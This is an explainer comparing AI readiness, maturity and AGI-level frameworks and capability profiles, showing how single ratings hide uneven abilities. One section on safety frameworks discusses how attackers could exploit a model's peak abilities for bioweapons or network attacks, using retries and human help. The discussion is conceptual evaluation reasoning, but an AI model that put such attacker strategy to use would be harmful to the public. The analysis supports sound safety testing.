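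Some safeguards around a model limit the damage from any failure, so they can help even when the model's weak spots are unknown. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates AI agents on 40 engineering criteria, many of them safeguards. The criteria include whether a run has a limit on steps, time or spending, and whether actions with real-world effects wait for a person's approval. An agent can earn up to seven "stripes", and it needs evidence from actual runs to earn more than two. If an agent misreads an order for 10 motors as 1,000, a buyer who has to approve every order may catch the mistake before it costs anything.

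The stripes do not show how often such mistakes happen. Naik and colleagues state that the stripes do not measure the capability of the underlying model. An agent that reads every order correctly and one that misreads a tenth of them could receive the same level, though the buyer would need to watch the second much more closely.

### Caps that depend on what developers admit

Vasquez and colleagues also use the abbreviation AIRL, but for a different scale, the Unified AI Readiness Level. They built it from MLTRL, the TRL definitions in *AI Watch*, and six dimensions of readiness that Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues proposed in 2019. A program called RAIL assigns the level from a written description of the project.

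RAIL first identifies the most realistic setting in which the developers have shown the system working. The levels for these settings are close to those of the TRL scale, but level 9 also requires monitoring for declining performance. The program then checks for gaps in the definition of the task, the existence and quality of the data, the right to use it, expert knowledge, and the choice and testing of the algorithm. A gap caps the level at 6 or 4, depending on how serious it is.

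level = min(level for the setting, six caps, certification cap)

The certification cap is 7 for an uncertified system in a regulated field. A medical program that hospitals use every day under close monitoring would normally earn a 9, but without certification it is limited to 7. If its developers also say that their right to the training data is unresolved, a cap of 4 applies, and its final level is 4.

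Six language-model agents each look for one kind of gap, a seventh judges the setting, and an eighth reviews the result. The reviewer can lower the level but not raise it, so impressive trial results can't outweigh a legal problem.

Two of the rules suit foundation models well. A project does not inherit the maturity of a ready-made component, so a start-up can't claim level 9 for an AI tax adviser just because the underlying model has a long track record in other uses. If developers test a narrow use but claim a broad one, they receive only the level their evidence supports for the broad use.

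RAIL's rule about missing information suits jagged models badly. RAIL caps a rating only when the description reveals a gap, and treats anything left out as neutral. The rule prevents a problem found by Vasquez and colleagues, that a single language model tended to invent gaps. But it also penalises candour. RAIL lowered a thesis on detecting tomatoes from 5 to 4 because its author had written that the classes in the real validation images were unbalanced. Without that sentence, the thesis would probably have kept its 5. Even honest developers of a jagged model will leave out weak spots they haven't noticed, and RAIL will treat those omissions as neutral.

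Vasquez and colleagues tested the program on ten master's and doctoral theses from one Mexican research centre, including the tomato thesis. The same language model, Qwen3 32B, rated each thesis in four ways.

| Scale and method | Average level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRL, one model | 4.7 | 4–6 |
| *AI Watch* version of TRL, one model | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| Unified AIRL, one model | 4.7 | 3–5 |
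| Unified AIRL, RAIL's panel of agents | 4.5 | 3–5 |

Using the *AI Watch* definitions, the model rated six of the ten theses at level 7, which requires a prototype in the operational environment. One of the six described an algorithm that had reconstructed a single object with a real camera. The model's output described this test as narrow but still rated the thesis at level 7. Vasquez and colleagues consider these ratings inflated, which seems right, given that the theses are student projects.

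It is harder to tell whether the panel of agents is better than the single model. The panel disagreed on only two theses, lowering both from level 5 to level 4, and took about 131 seconds per thesis instead of 22. No experts rated the theses, so the lower levels could be more accurate or just more cautious.

### Frameworks that look inside the model

None of these frameworks compares a model's separate abilities unless the assessors decide to test them separately. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (Guinard, 2026) comes a little closer, with nine levels for prompts, the instructions that a firm writes for a model. The scale covers the prompt and its settings, tests and records, but not the model itself. A prompt receives scores out of 100 for reliability, robustness to messy input, safety and compliance, record-keeping, and efficiency. Its level is the highest one whose minimums it meets, both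 overall and on each of the five scores.

In Guinard's example, a prompt scores 78, 83, 62, 70 and 55, and 68 overall. Level 4 requires at least 60, 60, 60, 50 and 40, and 65 overall, so the prompt qualifies. With a safety score of 59, it would have missed level 4 whatever its other scores.

The minimums stop a strong score from hiding a weak one, but each score covers a broad quality rather than a specific task. A prompt could earn a high score for reliability and still fail on every scanned table. The formula also lowers scores that vary between batches of tests, which would penalise an erratic model such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite but do much less to reveal the consistent errors of GPT-6.2 Astra. Guinard leaves open how to set the minimums for different fields.

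The US Department of Defense has considered a more direct method. Its AI office wanted a maturity model to match large language models to military uses, and *Maturity Model Opening Remarks* (Streilein, 2024) outlines one. Assessors would list the abilities a use requires, decide how much the use depends on each, and judge the language model against those needs. For the consultancy's audit reports, they would judge drafting, code review, chart reading and counting separately. This would show where the language model's abilities are uneven, at least among those listed. But Streilein presented the outline for discussion, without finished levels.

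The presentation also warns about automatic measurements, citing an experiment with SelfCheckGPT, a method that asks a model the same question several times and treats changing answers as a sign that the model is making things up. One version of the measure had almost no relationship with experts' judgements of accuracy, and another had none. The method would miss an error that a model repeats every time.

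*Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that gives an AI agent a separate level, from R0 to R5, for each task it supports. According to Naik and colleagues, benchmarks measure the levels by how well the agent does the task, not by how engineers built it. A travel agency's chatbot could therefore have a high level for finding flights and a low one for refunds.

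MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the ladder, cautions that most existing benchmarks serve research and are unreliable for making decisions about real use. They can suggest that a system is "Capable", which the consortium defines as giving correct results in usual circumstances. But it is hard to decide which circumstances are usual, as the parts supplier's tidy trial showed. Even rating each task separately can miss a weakness within a task.

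### Whether raters agree and levels predict failures

Contractors and a programme office disagreed over the maturity of the same missile parts, and people rating AI could easily disagree too. Naik and colleagues found no figures on how consistently people assigned levels in any of the maturity, readiness and governance models they examined for AI agents, so they measured consistency for their own model.

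Language models used AgentStripes to rate 30 public agents from their code and documentation. Seventeen agents earned one stripe and one earned two. The material the models reviewed did not include the files needed to determine the level of the other 12. Results stayed the same for 27 of the 30 agents when the models reviewed the same evidence again, but for only 11 of 22 when the evidence changed.

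Eleven out of 22 is a poor result when there are so few possible outcomes. If two groups of judges had handed out one stripe, two stripes and "undecided" at random, in the proportions above, the chance of a match would have been

(17/30)² + (1/30)² + (12/30)² ≈ 0.48

This comparison is rough because the 22 agents may have had a different mix of results, but it suggests that the levels depended heavily on which files the judges saw. Raters of a foundation model would have a similar problem if they chose different test tasks.

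The choice of scale also affects the rating. In the RAIL test, three of the ten theses received ratings three levels apart under the most and least generous methods, although the language model and the text were the same. Vasquez and colleagues leave a study of agreement between human raters to future work.

There is even less evidence that a level predicts what happens in use. The closest evidence comes from CLEAR, a 2025 framework that scores agents on cost, speed, effectiveness, assurance and reliability. Naik and colleagues report that its combined score correlated at 0.83 with the readiness ratings of 15 people who lead deployments at companies, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. The additional measurements evidently capture something practitioners care about. But the ratings were opinions rather than counts of failures, and these practitioners may be as likely as anyone else to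 overlook easy tasks.

GAO compared early ratings with later overruns for four products, too few to prove much. None of the AI frameworks comes with even a small comparison like this. Naik and colleagues say that no evidence of validity supports using their levels to approve an agent for use or to predict incidents, and they have planned a validation study.

In a fair test, two teams would rate the same systems independently, and someone would count the failures over the following year. The test should also include a simpler measure of risk, such as the error rate on a few hundred random cases from each user's own work. If the levels predicted failures no better than the simpler measure, firms might still want the reviews for legal or security reasons, but they would have little reason to trust the levels.

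### The case for a common language

Defenders of these frameworks could reply that a shared scale is useful even if it can't forecast failures. Lavin and colleagues want one mainly so that researchers, engineers, managers and customers can talk to one another. They describe a physics project by specialists in machine learning, particle physics and supercomputing from several countries. The physicists relied on a simulator with a million lines of code, which nobody could realistically rewrite. Level 3 made the team plan early for how the parts would fit together, so the team found a way to control the simulator's random choices from outside and leave the code intact. Lavin and colleagues believe the problem could have been insurmountable if the team had discovered it later.

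Review gates also force people to look for problems before they have committed money to a product. Lavin and colleagues cite a review of more than 2,000 studies that applied machine learning to COVID-19. It found that none of the models was fit for clinical use, because of flawed methods, bias or both. Independent reviewers would probably have caught some of those flaws earlier. Reviews can help in this way even if the final number is inaccurate. They could also help with jagged models if reviewers also asked which easy tasks the team had tried.

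The argument for a common language has become harder to make as scales have multiplied. In Vasquez and colleagues' own conversion table, a proof of concept on real data is at level 4 in MLTRL but level 5 on the Unified AIRL. Level 6 in MLTRL, where engineers write product-quality code, corresponds to level 7 on the Unified AIRL, which requires a prototype in real operation. The other AIRL, by Browne and colleagues, could put a system with years of successful use at level 1 if its data or governance fell short. A buyer who sees "AIRL 6" in a brochure therefore has to ask which scale the seller used and which use the rating covers.

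## Scales that grade general capability

Several organisations have published scales for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is, roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks that people can do. These scales measure capability but not track record, so a model could reach the top of one before it had any customers. They also grade AI in general instead of for one use, so jagged ability affects them more directly than it affects TRLs.

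### Levels of AGI

The best-known of these scales, from Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), places AI systems on a grid. The rows show performance compared with people, and the columns show generality, which is either narrow (a clearly defined set of tasks) or general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills).

| Level | Comparison with people | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
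|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2 Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4 Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None |
| 5 Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

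Level 0 is for tools without AI, such as calculators. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives level 4 a newer name, "Exceptional".

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A model's English writing, for example, is compared with that of people fluent in English. This makes the 50th percentile a much higher standard for tasks that few people can do. Nearly everyone can count mugs, so the median person with that skill is ordinary, whereas the median person who can write mathematical proofs is a specialist.

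Morris and colleagues grade what a system can do, whether or not anyone has put it to use. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert because it drew better than most people, but not as Virtuoso because it garbled text and drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. They add that it may have been only Competent in practice, since most users couldn't write the prompts that brought out its best work. A firm that wanted its own staff to make pictures with it would have needed to know the lower level.

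The grid also has only two values for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* and propose five. An agent at the top of their scale can do the full range of human cognitive tasks.

### What "most tasks" allows

To be rated at a general level, a system must reach that level on "most cognitive tasks". Suppose a system is tested on ten tasks. On nine of them, its percentiles among skilled adults are 99, 97, 96, 95, 94, 92, 91, 60 and 30, and it can't do the tenth, counting objects in a picture, at all. Its general level depends on how many of the ten tasks count as "most".

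| Tasks that must reach the level | Score that decides | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 92 | Expert |
| 7 of 10 | 91 | Expert |
| 8 of 10 | 60 | Competent |
| 9 of 10 | 30 | Emerging |
| 10 of 10 | Cannot do the task | None |

If seven of the ten tasks are enough, the three lowest scores don't affect the rating, so the system would stay at Expert even if it lost the ability to do those tasks. Another system at the 60th percentile on all ten would be rated only Competent, although it would be the better choice for counting objects.

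Morris and colleagues decline to set the share. They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, since people have gaps too and are still generally intelligent. Yet they also say that a system hasn't reached a level if testers can find tasks that people can typically do and it can't. They reconcile these statements by having testers keep adding new tasks. Eventually, they argue, any undiscovered failures will be too specialised or unusual to matter. That is plausible for a system with a human pattern of abilities, but a jagged system's last failures may be on ordinary tasks, as GPT-6.2 Astra's were in *Humanity's First Exam*.

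In the 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and a mostly different group of colleagues return to the levels and describe a level as "a floor of capability above which spikes rise". Read literally, this means the system in the example would lose its Expert level, because its weakest ability is counting. But they also mention "lagging valleys" of lower performance, so their floor is a general baseline that a system can fall below in some areas, not a strict capability floor. A buyer therefore shouldn't read "Competent" as a promise of competence at everything.

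Other researchers set a standard for all abilities rather than most. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), also at Google DeepMind, divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would expect a system that beat the median person on all ten to do well in many real-world situations, but would consider a score below the median on even one a significant weakness. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) is stricter still. An agent reaches a level only if it clears a threshold in every family of abilities, and its score for a family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family.

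Few people would pass a test of being above the median in everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, the share who did would be

0.5^10 ≈ 0.1%

Human abilities tend to go together, which makes it easier for one person to score above the median on all ten faculties. If the scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about 9% of people (1 in 11) would do so. A system that failed on one faculty could therefore still be more balanced than most of the people whose work it would do.

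Even when a scale requires a model to pass on every faculty, the model can have weak spots within one. Each faculty's score combines results from many tasks, so a model with excellent perception overall could still miscount mugs. Burnell and colleagues say that anyone deploying a system in a specific setting must also test it on the work it will do there.

### Ten domains and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a score out of 100 instead of levels. A score of 100 means AGI, defined as AI that matches or exceeds both the breadth and the quality of a well-educated adult's thinking. The score covers ten domains, each worth 10 points, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests.

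The table gives the scores they published for two OpenAI models, and adds an invented system that is about equally good at everything.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Invented even system |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 6 |
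| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **57** |

GPT-5 and the even system have the same total score but suit different jobs. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, so it could help a student with calculus but would not remember the next day which topics the student found hard. The even system would remember many of those topics but get much of the calculus wrong.

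Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score "could be misleading", since a system with 90 points but none for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They compare the mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts. They recommend reporting all ten scores, but people are likely to quote the total.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that strong abilities can disguise weak ones. A model can keep a long document or conversation in its working memory, which looks like long-term memory until a job lasts for weeks. It can look facts up with a search tool, which hides how unreliably it recalls them. They call these workarounds "capability contortions". The workarounds distort a scale of general ability, but a firm that needs one job done may reasonably regard them as good engineering, like the consultancy's script for counting table entries, provided they keep working until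 the job is finished.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to repair the total by penalising imbalance. He replaces the ordinary average of the ten scores with a generalised mean:

M_p = ((s_1^p + s_2^p + … + s_10^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s_1 to s_10 are the domain scores, and p sets how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, M is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit, M approaches the lowest score. Fourati calculates M for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. GPT-5's score drops from 58%, which he uses instead of 57%, to 24%, and GPT-4's drops from 27% to 7%.

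The penalty is in the right direction, but its size is partly arbitrary. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. With a constant a hundred times smaller, the same model would score about 10%. Raising its memory storage score from 0 to 30% of full marks would add three points to the ordinary average and about 40 to the geometric mean.

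Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where versions of the model scored between 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because percentages from two different tests need not match. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychological theory determines the domains, but the weights and the method of combining the domain scores are still a choice.

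The scores are also out of date. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the 2025 scores. Anyone can grade a newer model by hand using the tasks the framework describes, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may give different scores.

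### Nine scales without a total

*Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, 2025) rates abilities separately on nine five-level scales: language, vision, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, object handling by robots, general robotic intelligence, memory combined with learning and knowledge, and critical thinking combined with metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). The top level of each scale is full human equivalence. A team of 32 experts wrote the technical chapters, and another 25 reviewed them. The report rates the AI systems of the time at level 2 or 3 on every scale and links the ratings to published evidence where it existed.

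Each level of the indicators describes what systems can do "accurately and consistently", so an occasional success isn't enough. This makes the indicators more like a readiness scale than the Levels of AGI are. The indicators also rank capabilities by how hard they are for AI rather than for people. This avoids one of the errors that jagged ability causes, but the order may need revising whenever different tasks are hard for a new kind of model.

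The separate scales show policymakers that AI may be further along in language than in handling objects. They are less useful to a buyer because the experts rated AI systems in general rather than particular products. A single level for vision also covers both reading a chart and counting bolts, so a model's capabilities can be jagged within one scale.

The OECD published the indicators as a beta version, with a full version to follow once it had feedback and a procedure for updates. According to Futurium's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, the OECD planned to keep the ratings current in 2026 and link them to the tasks that make up jobs. The second plan led to *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026), which compares AI's abilities with what each occupation requires. Some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robots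 and machine vision, a difference that a single level for AI as a whole could not have shown. Office and administrative work matches current AI most closely, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*.

### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI showed its staff a five-stage scale in July 2024. The company's document reached the public through Bloomberg, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) repeats its definitions:

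1. Chatbots: AI that can converse
2. Reasoners: human-level problem-solving
3. Agents: systems that can take actions
4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organisation

PYMNTS, a business news site that also drew on Bloomberg's report, adds that Reasoners should solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate, and that Agents should be able to act on a user's behalf for several days. At the time, OpenAI put itself at stage 1 and thought it was close to stage 2.

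These one-line definitions don't specify how many tasks a system must manage or how reliably, so nobody can say exactly when a model completed a stage. The first products did appear in roughly the expected order: chatbots, then models trained to reason at length, then agents that carry out tasks on a computer.

But models entered later stages without completing earlier ones. In 2026, OpenAI's agents were already helping with its research, which belongs to stage 4. They still failed at more than half of the tasks that lasted two to four hours, while the definition of stage 3 describes work lasting several days. Claude Fable 5 counts as a Reasoner on some problems but not on others, such as those it failed in *An Exam for Active Observers*. AlphaFold, a narrow system, was helping biologists before ChatGPT existed, though OpenAI presumably had general systems in mind.

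The stages measure different things, so there was never a strong reason to expect a strict order. Stage 2 is about the quality of thinking, stage 3 about independence, and stage 5 about the amount and variety of work. A system can act alone for days while reasoning badly. The stages are more useful as a list of products OpenAI hoped to build than as a cumulative scale, where reaching one level guarantees the ones below it.

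### Dangerous peaks and dependable floors

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs extra protection. According to Morris and colleagues, developers use these frameworks to look for spikes in a few dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological or chemical weapons or attack computer networks. Anthropic based the levels in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, on those that laboratories use for handling germs. Each level pairs dangerous capabilities with the measures Anthropic must take to contain the model or restrict its use. The models of 2023 were at level 2.

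A model can be dangerous without being generally capable. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI", which can design and produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which can run complex attacks on power grids or banks. They say either could arrive before AGI.

A model's strongest ability matters for danger because a person who wants to do harm can choose the task. If a model is excellent at finding flaws in software, an attacker will use it for that, even if it can't count bolts. A parts supplier can't choose which photographs it receives, so the model's weakest relevant ability matters most.

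An attack also has a weakest step, however. Morris and colleagues point out that planning one usually takes a combination of reasoning, programming and specialist knowledge. If we could put abilities on a common scale, the danger from a model acting alone would be

danger = the highest, over all threats, of the lowest ability among the steps of that threat

This is why Morris and colleagues regard a rising floor as a warning sign. A jagged model may need human help to carry out a long plan that a smoother one could carry out alone. But an attacker can provide that help. Someone with laboratory skills but no knowledge of virology needs the model only for the virology, so its other weaknesses offer little protection.

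Attackers can also try again when they fail. Suppose a model finds a usable flaw in a program on 20% of tries, and the tries are independent. An attacker who makes 20 tries has a chance of at least one success of

1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 99%

A security firm that gave the model 20 programs to check, with one try each, could expect it to find flaws in only about four. Retrying helps an attacker most when results are quick to test, as they often are with software. It helps much less with a pathogen, which takes time and equipment to test.

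Testers who want to know whether a model is dangerous should give it good tools, expert prompts and many tries, because an attacker may do the same. If the model fails, the result is reassuring only if they made a serious effort to get it to succeed. When testing whether a firm can depend on the model, they should instead use the prompts ordinary staff would write and count every failure.

One model can properly receive a high rating from the first group and a low rating from the second.

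| What the testers want to know | What they find | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model help someone break into a network? | It finds a usable flaw on one try in five | High, so it needs strong safeguards |
| Can the supplier rely on it to count parts? | It miscounts one warehouse photograph in ten | Low, so it isn't ready |

A rating halfway between the two would lead the developer to put too few safeguards on the model and the supplier to trust it too much.

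Low ability in one area can make a system more dangerous. Morris and colleagues describe a "Golem Problem", in which a system has superhuman skill in one field but lacks the common sense to use it safely. They had already warned in their 2023 paper about the order in which a model acquires abilities, since one that learned a lot of chemical engineering before it could reason well about ethics might be dangerous. A developer who tested only for a system's strongest abilities would miss both problems.

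### What rough milestones are good for

Defenders of general scales can accept all this and still want milestones. Morris and colleagues model their levels of AGI on the levels of driving automation, because those gave engineers and policymakers a clear way to discuss progress. They hope the AGI levels will do the same, with each tied to particular tests and risks.

An argument in September 2026 shows why definitions help. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* supported Huang's claim, but with criteria that the research firm had published in August 2025. Forrester's scale has four stages, and the firm had expected AI to reach the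 first, "competent" AGI, between 2026 and 2030.

Forrester found that Astra could build its own tools but lost what it had learned when a session ended and was weak at collaborating with people. Because Forrester reported these gaps, readers who think they disqualify Astra can see where they disagree. However, Forrester was judging its own forecast, and its label could confuse people who know the Google DeepMind scale. Forrester's "competent AGI" works in one field under close supervision, while a "Competent" system on the DeepMind scale matches the median skilled adult on most tasks.

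Forecasters also need a measure that researchers calculate the same way every year. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. A forecaster can extend that trend without knowing what Fable 5 is bad at. The index is less reliable for choosing between models with similar scores. GPT-5.5 Pro scored less than a point below Fable 5, well within the margin of error for either.

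Morris and colleagues defend levels on similar grounds in their 2026 paper. They expect a model with a low general level to have limited effects on society even if it is brilliant at mathematics, because most valuable work also takes some memory and planning. They also think a jagged model that is strong in the right areas could transform whole industries long before AI reaches human level in every ability. A forecaster would therefore need to track a model's strongest abilities as well as its general level.

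Milestones help forecasters only if someone keeps measuring progress toward them. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues predicted that AI was unlikely to score 100% on their scale within a year. They were probably right, but they have not published newer scores to show how close the best models came.

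## Replacing the single level with a profile

A buyer can learn little from a total score such as 57% about how good a model is at each thing a particular job involves. A capability profile gives a separate score for each ability. To base a decision on the profile, the buyer also needs a description of the job in terms of the same abilities, to compare what the model can do with what the job requires.

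Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe tasks and models on the same scales. They call their set of annotated questions ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", a name now also used for the whole method. *Nature* published the work on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

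### Scoring tasks and models on the same scales

ADeLe starts by grading the tasks. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each of which grades one kind of demand a question makes, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven rubrics cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. As a rule of thumb, one person in ten can answer a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, and one in 1,000 at level 4.

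GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 text questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. A puzzle about which As must be Bs might get a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for understanding other minds. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of 900 questions and settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. Agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

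To score a model on one ability, such as knowledge of natural science, the researchers use only questions that place no higher demand on any other ability. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve to the points. The model's score is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, scores 4.3 in natural science.

This score is less sensitive than an average to the mix of questions. Llama got 62% of the natural science questions right. If testers included the hardest ones 500 times over, its average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability score would not change. The mix matters in practice too. Microsoft's research summary *ADeLe* reports that one model can score above 90% on some "reasoning" tests and below 15% on others, because the tests demand very different amounts of reasoning.

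A 50% success rate is far too low for most jobs, however, and the ability score doesn't reveal how much easier a task has to be before the model becomes dependable. That depends on how steep the curve is:

success rate at demand d = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here a is the ability and k is the steepness of the curve. Suppose two models both have an ability of 4.3, but k is 3 for one and 1 for the other. The first gets at least 99% of questions right up to a demand level of about 2.8, while the second doesn't reach 99% even at level 0. A buyer therefore needs to see the whole curve. Zhou and colleagues found steep curves for attention and much flatter ones for knowledge of social science. They also found that some weak models failed often even at the lowest levels.

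### How well demands predict success

The simplest way for a firm to use a profile is to look for a demand that exceeds the model's matching ability. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a statistical predictor for each of 15 language models. It estimates the model's chance of success from a question's 18 demands and a score for how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two predictors that use the question's wording, one based on numerical summaries of the words and the other a small fine-tuned Llama model.

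The table shows how well each predictor separated successes from failures, measured by AUROC. This is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does a model's average accuracy, because it gives every question the same probability of success.

| Questions to predict | Demand scores | Word summaries | Fine-tuned Llama |
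|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The demand scores predict no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they predict better on unfamiliar ones, which matter more to a firm considering a new use. Once the questions are scored, training a predictor takes about four seconds on a laptop chip, while fine-tuning Llama took about 300 hours on a graphics processor.

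Microsoft puts the method's accuracy on new tasks at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. The matching figure in the 2025 paper is an AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which doesn't mean that 88% of predictions are right. Accuracy would be a weak test anyway, because predicting that GPT-4o would get every question right would have been correct 71% of the time.

A readiness decision depends on the predicted success rate itself, not just on which questions are riskier. On new benchmarks, predicted and actual rates differed by 3.7 percentage points on average, and by 5.8 points for GPT-4o. A firm that needs 98% of its invoices read correctly can't tell from such a prediction whether it will get 98% or 93%. It can use profiles to shortlist models, but it still has to test those models on its own invoices.

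Predictions were worst for the models that reason at length. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. All 15 models are now well out of date, and the questions would presumably be even easier for current ones, so the set needs harder questions to be of much use in assessing them.

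### From abilities to jobs

In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues applied the idea to office, warehouse and sales work. They used about 19,500 benchmark questions to estimate the abilities of six models from Google and OpenAI. They also asked 410 employees to pick the five most important activities in their jobs and to divide 100 points for each activity among the five abilities it needs most. A model's suitability for an activity is the average of its abilities, weighted by those points.

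Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities. When the researchers varied how far strengths could make up for weaknesses, the top model changed for only one activity, administration. This is good evidence for single ratings, because one overall score would have led almost every employer to the same model. The six models had similar strengths (factual memory, language and social understanding) and similar weaknesses (planning and reasoning about objects). Most activities also required much the same abilities.

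But these scores only rank the models, and the best of the six may still not be good enough. As Prunty and colleagues acknowledge, the employees' points measure how important an ability is, not how much of it the work requires. For example, arithmetic may be a cashier's most important skill even if the job needs only a little of it.

*RouteAlign* (2026), a method for choosing a model for each incoming task, keeps a separate score for each ability at each level of difficulty, so a model's success at hard arithmetic doesn't count as evidence that it can do easy arithmetic. This suits jagged models well. If nobody has tested a model on an ability that the task needs, that ability adds nothing to the model's score for that task. Missing information therefore counts against the model, whereas the RAIL program treats it as neutral.

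### The jaggedness profile and index

Morris and colleagues use profiles for a different purpose, which is to compare a model's pattern of strengths with people's. Their jaggedness profile lists the model's z for each task, which is its distance from the human average in standard deviations. They limit z to a range from −C to C, for example with C = 3, so that one extreme result can't dominate:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, z))

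The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these values over N tasks, where m is their mean:

J = √(((z′_1 − m)² + (z′_2 − m)² + … + (z′_N − m)²) / N)

They illustrate it with two Gemini models and two tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Mean | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.50. The newer model improved at both tasks but much more at the puzzles, so its index is lower. A third task could reverse the result. If both models scored −3 on counting tangled loops, the index would be 2.05 for the older model and 2.19 for the newer one.

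The indices also depend on the choice of human group, since the mathematics scores are relative to competition entrants. Suppose ordinary adults would average 1 out of 15 in the competition, with a standard deviation of 2. Compared with them, both models would reach the upper limit of 3 in mathematics, and their indices would rise to about 2.0 and 1.3.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) offers a possible remedy. It takes questions that some group of people has already answered and estimates what share of the world's population would get each one right, using a language model to help adjust for differences such as schooling and language. The method puts every test on the same human scale, but the scale's accuracy depends on those estimates.

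Limiting the values hides differences at the bottom of the range, where a buyer most needs detail. People's scores differ very little on a task that nearly everyone can do, so even a small shortfall is many standard deviations. Suppose people average 96% at counting mugs, with a standard deviation of two points. A model that scores 88% has a z of −4, and one that scores 4% has a z of −46. The limit turns both into −3, though the first model makes occasional mistakes and the second can hardly count. The limit also hides differences between extreme strengths, and Morris and colleagues concede that it is somewhat arbitrary.

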